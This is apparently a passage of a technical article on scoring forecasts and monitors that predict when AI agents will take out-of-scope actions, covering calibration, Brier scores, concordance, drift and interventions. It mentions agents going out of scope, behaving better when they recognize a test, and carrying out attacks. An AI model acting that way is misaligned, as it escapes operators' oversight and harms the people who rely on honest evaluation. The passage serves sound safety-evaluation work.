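For the invented runs still going after block 1, the earlier forecasts gave an out-of-scope risk of 14.7% for runs with three or more errors and 4.5% for runs with fewer. Both figures come from the same 600 runs they describe, so they necessarily fit those runs. The operator has to test the forecasts on other runs to find out whether they will be accurate next month.

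### Setting up the test

The analyst first writes down the event types and the horizon, for example "the first event by the end of block 3". When Sierra and colleagues compared models on breast cancer data, the ranking changed with the horizon. An analyst who chooses the horizon after seeing the scores can therefore choose which model ranks first.

The data must then be split into training and test sets. If the batch has 20 runs of each of 50 tasks, a random split would put runs of every task in both sets, and a model could score well by learning which tasks went badly. Holding out every run of ten tasks tests the model on tasks it wasn't trained on. If the operator repeats the same tasks every week, the model can legitimately use what it learned about each one, and the test runs only need to come from different dates than the training runs.

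The test runs should come from later dates than the training runs, because the operator will use the forecast on later runs. They also need as much time for review as the training runs had, since events that nobody has found yet make a forecast look too high. All the landmarks of one run should be on the same side of the split, and so should all the agents in a group that exchanged messages.

The analyst then picks three simple baselines. The first is the Aalen–Johansen estimate, which gives every run the same 6.9% risk of an out-of-scope action. The second is the rate of such actions in earlier runs of the same task, and the third is a small regression on facts known before the run starts. A model that follows the agent step by step is worth using only if it beats all three.

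The analyst scores the forecasts only after that. *Validation of discrete time‐to‐event prediction models in the presence of competing risks* (Heyard, Timsit and Held, 2019) adapts the usual measures to models that count time in steps, as agent logs do. The paper's data were on pneumonia in intensive care.

### Calibration

A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For each event type, the analyst divides the Aalen–Johansen incidence in the test runs by the average forecast. This observed/expected (O/E) ratio should be close to 1.

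A test has to account for competing events correctly when calculating the observed figure, or it will repeat the model's mistake. Ramspek, Teece and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation*, checked a widely recommended equation for kidney failure on 13,489 Swedish patients. When the researchers treated deaths as censoring, as the equation's developers had, the five-year forecasts looked excellent, but the O/E ratio was 0.76 once death was counted as a competing event. Among the tenth of patients with the highest forecasts, the equation predicted kidney failure in 81%, but 58% had it.

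The same would happen with the invented runs. The Kaplan–Meier forecast of 10.6% would pass a Kaplan–Meier test perfectly, but its true O/E ratio is 6.9/10.6, or 0.65.

An observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio near 1 for all runs together can result from errors that cancel out, so the analyst should also check each range of forecasts and each kind of task. Small test sets make these checks less reliable. With 200 test runs, we expect about 14 out-of-scope actions, so chance alone could easily put the O/E ratio anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, even before the runs are split into groups.

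Forecasts of rare events need the closest check. For AI agents, the rarest type of event will often be the one the operator fears most. In *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks*, Alberge, Haugomat and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested were worst calibrated on the rarest event type.

A simple way to correct a model's forecasts is to subtract the average error at each time. If the forecasts average 9% and the observed incidence is 6.9%, every forecast drops by 2.1 percentage points. But this would push a forecast of 1% below zero. A second method, which rescales the probabilities of all the event types together, is therefore safer for individual runs.

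Calibration doesn't measure how well a forecast separates runs that will have an adverse event from runs that won't. If 6.9% of runs have one, a forecast of 6.9% for every run is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which run to watch.

### The Brier score and the log likelihood

The Brier score measures calibration and the ability to tell runs apart in one number. For event type k at horizon t, it is the average squared error

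BS_k(t) = (1/n) × Σ w_i × [y_i − F_k(t | x_i)]²

Here y_i is 1 if run i had event k first by time t, and 0 otherwise. The weight w_i corrects for censoring with the inverse-probability weights described earlier, and is zero for a run that dropped out before t without an event. In the invented batch, the weights are 1 for events in block 1, 1.17 for block 2, and 1.4 for block 3 and for runs that reached the budget. The 59 logged out-of-scope actions then count as 69 out of 1,000. Always forecasting 6.9% scores

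0.069 × 0.931² + 0.931 × 0.069² = 0.064

Lower scores are better, and a useful model has to score below 0.064. That threshold is low only because the event is rare. Even a forecast of 0% for every run would score 0.069.

A useful model may score only slightly better than the baseline. For runs still going after block 1, a forecast of 7% for every run scores 0.0655. The forecasts of 14.7% and 4.5% would score 0.0636 if they held exactly in new runs. That is an improvement of only 3%, even though one group has about three times the risk of the other. Because the raw score means little by itself, reports should give the gain over a baseline and the uncertainty in that gain.

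The held-out log likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to what happened in each test run. The model gave a 2.8% probability to going out of scope in block 2, so a run that did so contributes ln 0.028, or −3.6. For a run censored after block 1, we know only that no event had occurred by then. The model gave that a 70% probability, so the run contributes ln 0.70, or −0.36.

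Log likelihood penalizes overconfidence about rare events much more than squared error does. Suppose one model gives an agent a 1% chance of going out of scope, another gives it 0.01%, and the agent then does so. The models' squared errors are 0.98 and nearly 1.00, but their log likelihoods are −4.6 and −9.2. A model that had ruled the event out would score minus infinity. But the total log likelihood can hide a poor forecast for one event type. Of the 690 events in the invented batch, 530 are harmless ends, so predicting those slightly better could raise the total by more than poor forecasts of out-of-scope actions lower it.

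Both measures are strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities get the best expected score. This depends on handling censoring correctly. If a monitor halted the riskiest runs and the weights didn't account for that, forecasts that are too low would get better expected Brier scores than the true probabilities.

### Concordance

The concordance index, or C-index, is the fraction of pairs of runs in which the run with the higher forecast has the event sooner. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With competing events, an agent that finished its task at step 40 has to count as never going out of scope. Ramspek and colleagues describe one way to do this, which is to set the agent's event time to infinity.

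The C-index depends only on the order of the forecasts, so doubling every forecast doesn't change it, and neither does Alberge and colleagues' subtraction. But an operator who halts runs above a 10% risk would halt very different numbers of runs before and after either change, so that operator can't use the C-index to decide which forecast to use.

The C-index can be higher for a misspecified model than for a correct one when the question is whether something happens by a fixed time, as Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2018) show in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*. Suppose two agents go out of scope, one at step 20 and one at step 180. Both count equally in a forecast of whether this happens within the first 200 steps, but a model gets a higher C-index if it ranks the first agent as riskier. A time-dependent AUC avoids this by comparing runs that had the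 event by the fixed time with runs that didn't.

Researchers rely on the C-index anyway. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *Position: Stop Chasing the C-index when Evaluating Survival Analysis Models*. They surveyed 92 papers from 2023 to 2025, and the great majority reported only the C-index, according to *The C-index illusion* (2026).

### Hard tasks or bad runs

A model can also score well on a ranking measure by predicting something easier than what the operator asked for. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, October 2026) examines forecasts of whether an agent will fail its task. Published predictors often have a reported AUROC of 0.85 to 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one.

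One paper opens with an example in which an agent attempts two coding tasks ten times each, failing the first task once and the second nine times. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate assigns a risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second. The 10 failed and 10 successful runs form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and it ties on the 18 pairs that come from the same task. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.90, even though the predictor can't distinguish failed runs from successful runs of the same task.

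In general,

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks)

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same model attempting the same task. In the example w is 18%. In the study's collections of runs it was at most 0.07%, so the pooled figure shows almost nothing about individual runs.

The study used four collections of repeated attempts by agents at the same tasks. They contained about 164,000 runs in total, mostly on coding tasks. The study compared each predictor's score on runs pooled across tasks with its score on runs of the same task.

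| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The task's failure rate in other attempts, ignoring the current run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Published monitor EarlyEval, before the agent acts | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| Published monitor Automata, after one turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| Model of the agent's actions, after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| The same model, after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

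All rows except EarlyEval's come from runs of three Llama-3 models. On runs of a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the score within tasks stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 for the first 20 turns. Probes of two other models' activations averaged about 0.51.

Some earlier results also leaked information about the run's final length. Automata's developers had measured it at points such as 25% of the way through a run, which can't be located until the final length is known. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% point, compared with 0.566 at a fixed turn where it had about as much input. The final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

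Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets to test whether the predictions helped. With two million tokens, one model solved 162 tasks when they were chosen by difficulty and 53 when they were taken in turn. For the other model, adding a monitor that aborted unpromising runs after five turns made no detectable difference. Aborting would have helped only if the monitor had reached a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, but early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55.

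Those thresholds apply to monitors used to save tokens. Stopping a break-in matters far more than stopping a wasted run, so a weaker monitor could still be worth using for that purpose. The study also treats all failures as one category. An agent about to leave its permitted area may give clearer signs than one about to get a bug fix wrong, but nobody has yet run the same test for out-of-scope actions.

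The warning still applies to the made-up forecasts of 14.7% and 4.5%. If the runs with three or more errors all came from hard tasks, the error count would only indicate that a task was hard. The analyst can check this by comparing runs of the same task with different error counts. The AgentLogs result needs a similar check.

### Which models forecast best

Two comparisons from 2026 tested competing-risks models side by side. Neither used agent logs.

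Sierra and colleagues ran three regression models, a random forest and two neural networks on five medical data sets. The regressions were often competitive and took much less computing. One network, DeSurv, had the best time-averaged Brier score on three data sets, while the other, DeepHit, often came last. The gaps were small. On the breast cancer data, average scores ranged from 0.152 for DeSurv to 0.156 for DeepHit, with overlapping intervals. Models with similar scores could still predict quite different risks for the same patient.

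How the researchers tuned DeepHit mattered more. Tuning it to maximize one version of the C-index rather than minimize the Brier score raised that index from 0.63 to 0.68 but worsened the Brier score from 0.156 to 0.165.

DeepHit's poor results may come more from its loss (the quantity a network minimizes in training) than from its design. In *The Loss or the Architecture?*, Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis (2026) trained four networks with each of three losses on ten competing-risks data sets. Changing the loss moved the Brier gain over Aalen–Johansen by 0.053, compared with 0.027 for changing the network. The best loss fits cumulative incidence directly and weights the data for censoring. Training DeepHit's network with that loss raised its median gain from 0.12 to 0.26. The C-index barely changed across losses and networks, and the two calibration measures gave conflicting results.

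The winning loss and the Brier score both use weights to correct for censoring, so a mistake in the weights could affect training and testing in the same way. This is a bigger concern for agents, whose monitors halt runs selectively, than for a registry that closes on a fixed date. Both comparisons also left out covariates that change over time, which a live forecast depends on. For an operator with a few dozen out-of-scope actions, a simple regression at fixed landmark times is a sensible first choice, and a network should replace it only if it predicts better on held-out runs.

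A better score may not change any decision. Sierra and colleagues therefore calculate net benefit, which is the number of correct alarms minus the number of false ones, with false alarms weighted according to the user's risk threshold. For an operator who would review any run with at least a 10% risk, nine false alarms cancel out one catch. Reviewing the 150 invented runs with three or more errors catches 22 that go out of scope and raises 128 false alarms, for a net benefit of 22 − 128/9, or about 8 catches. Reviewing all 600 runs gives a net benefit of about −20. At a threshold of 3%, the operator would review every run with or without the forecast, because the risk is above 3% both for runs with three or more errors and for the rest.

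### When conditions change

A forecast that worked on one version of an agent may fail on the next, because a new model can change both the risk and the signs that precede it. Across 17 models in one of their collections, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were harder to predict from the run. The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Other differences between the models may explain some of this drop, but an operator who upgrades shouldn't assume that an old monitor still works.

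A cumulative sum, a quality-control method from the 1950s, can detect a change in risk. To watch for a doubling of the 6.9% risk, the operator starts at zero, adds 9 points for each run that goes out of scope, subtracts 1 for each run that doesn't, and never lets the total fall below zero. The 9 to 1 ratio comes from comparing how likely each outcome is at 13.8% and at 6.9%. With an alarm at 52 points, a doubling takes a little over 110 runs to detect on average, and a false alarm occurs about once in 3,000 runs. Runs of the same task tend to end the same way, which makes false alarms more frequent, and slow reviews delay real alarms.

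After an alarm, the analyst should look at the mix of tasks and at each event type's hazard in each block to find out what changed. In the invented example, harder tasks raised the risk from 6.9% to 8.3% without changing the out-of-scope hazard.

Old data can become misleading gradually or all at once. Suppose a new version of an agent acts outside its scope in 12 of its first 100 runs. Pooling these with the 1,000 old runs gives a rate of 7.4%, which mostly reflects the old version. The new runs alone give 12%, with an interval from about 7% to 20%. Counting each old run as a tenth of a run gives 9.5%. The analyst can choose the weight that best predicts the latest runs. A change in permissions is a stronger reason to start again with new data. Once an agent has write access to a second server, the analyst can't use old logs to estimate how often it would misuse that access.

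Agents may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Suppose an agent recognizes 80% of its tests and goes out of scope in 2% of those, but in 8% of the runs it takes for real work. It would then go out of scope in 3.2% of all tests (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8%). A forecast of 3.2% would look perfectly calibrated on any number of further tests, even though the risk in real use would be 8%. Tests can also overstate the risk, since some of the agents in the incidents described earlier stopped an attack once they realized the target was real. A forecast built from tests therefore needs scoring on real runs.

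### Forecasts that trigger an intervention

Acting on a forecast can make it look wrong. Of the 150 invented runs with three or more errors, we expect 22 to go out of scope. If a person steps in on all 150 and prevents three quarters of the out-of-scope actions, the log will contain only five or six, and the O/E ratio will be about 0.25. A model retrained on that log would underestimate how often runs with errors go out of scope when nobody steps in, and an operator who relied on it might stop stepping in.

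Before anyone acts on the forecasts, the operator can record them for a few weeks and score them against what happens. Once the operator starts acting on them, it can leave a random fifth of flagged runs alone and count each one five times in the scoring, so that they represent all the flagged runs. In this batch, that sample would contain 30 runs and about four out-of-scope actions, so a useful test would take many batches. Where an out-of-scope action would do serious harm, the sampled runs can continue in a replica, as with the halted runs.

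Assigning the intervention at random also shows whether it helps, which scores on old logs cannot show. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study in which a critic predicted failures well but lowered an agent's success rate, because its interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

### What to demand from a published forecast

- the event types, the clock and the horizon, with a statement that the developers fixed them before scoring
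- test runs from later dates and, if the forecast is for new work, from new tasks
- the number of events of each type in the test data
- predicted and observed incidence for each event type, with rival events counted as competing events
- the gain in Brier score or log likelihood over a constant forecast and over the task's own record, with intervals that allow for repeated tasks
- the score within tasks, at points that an operator could identify during a live run
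- the model version, permissions, monitoring and budget behind the data, and whether the runs were tests or real work
- whether anyone acted on the forecasts during the test
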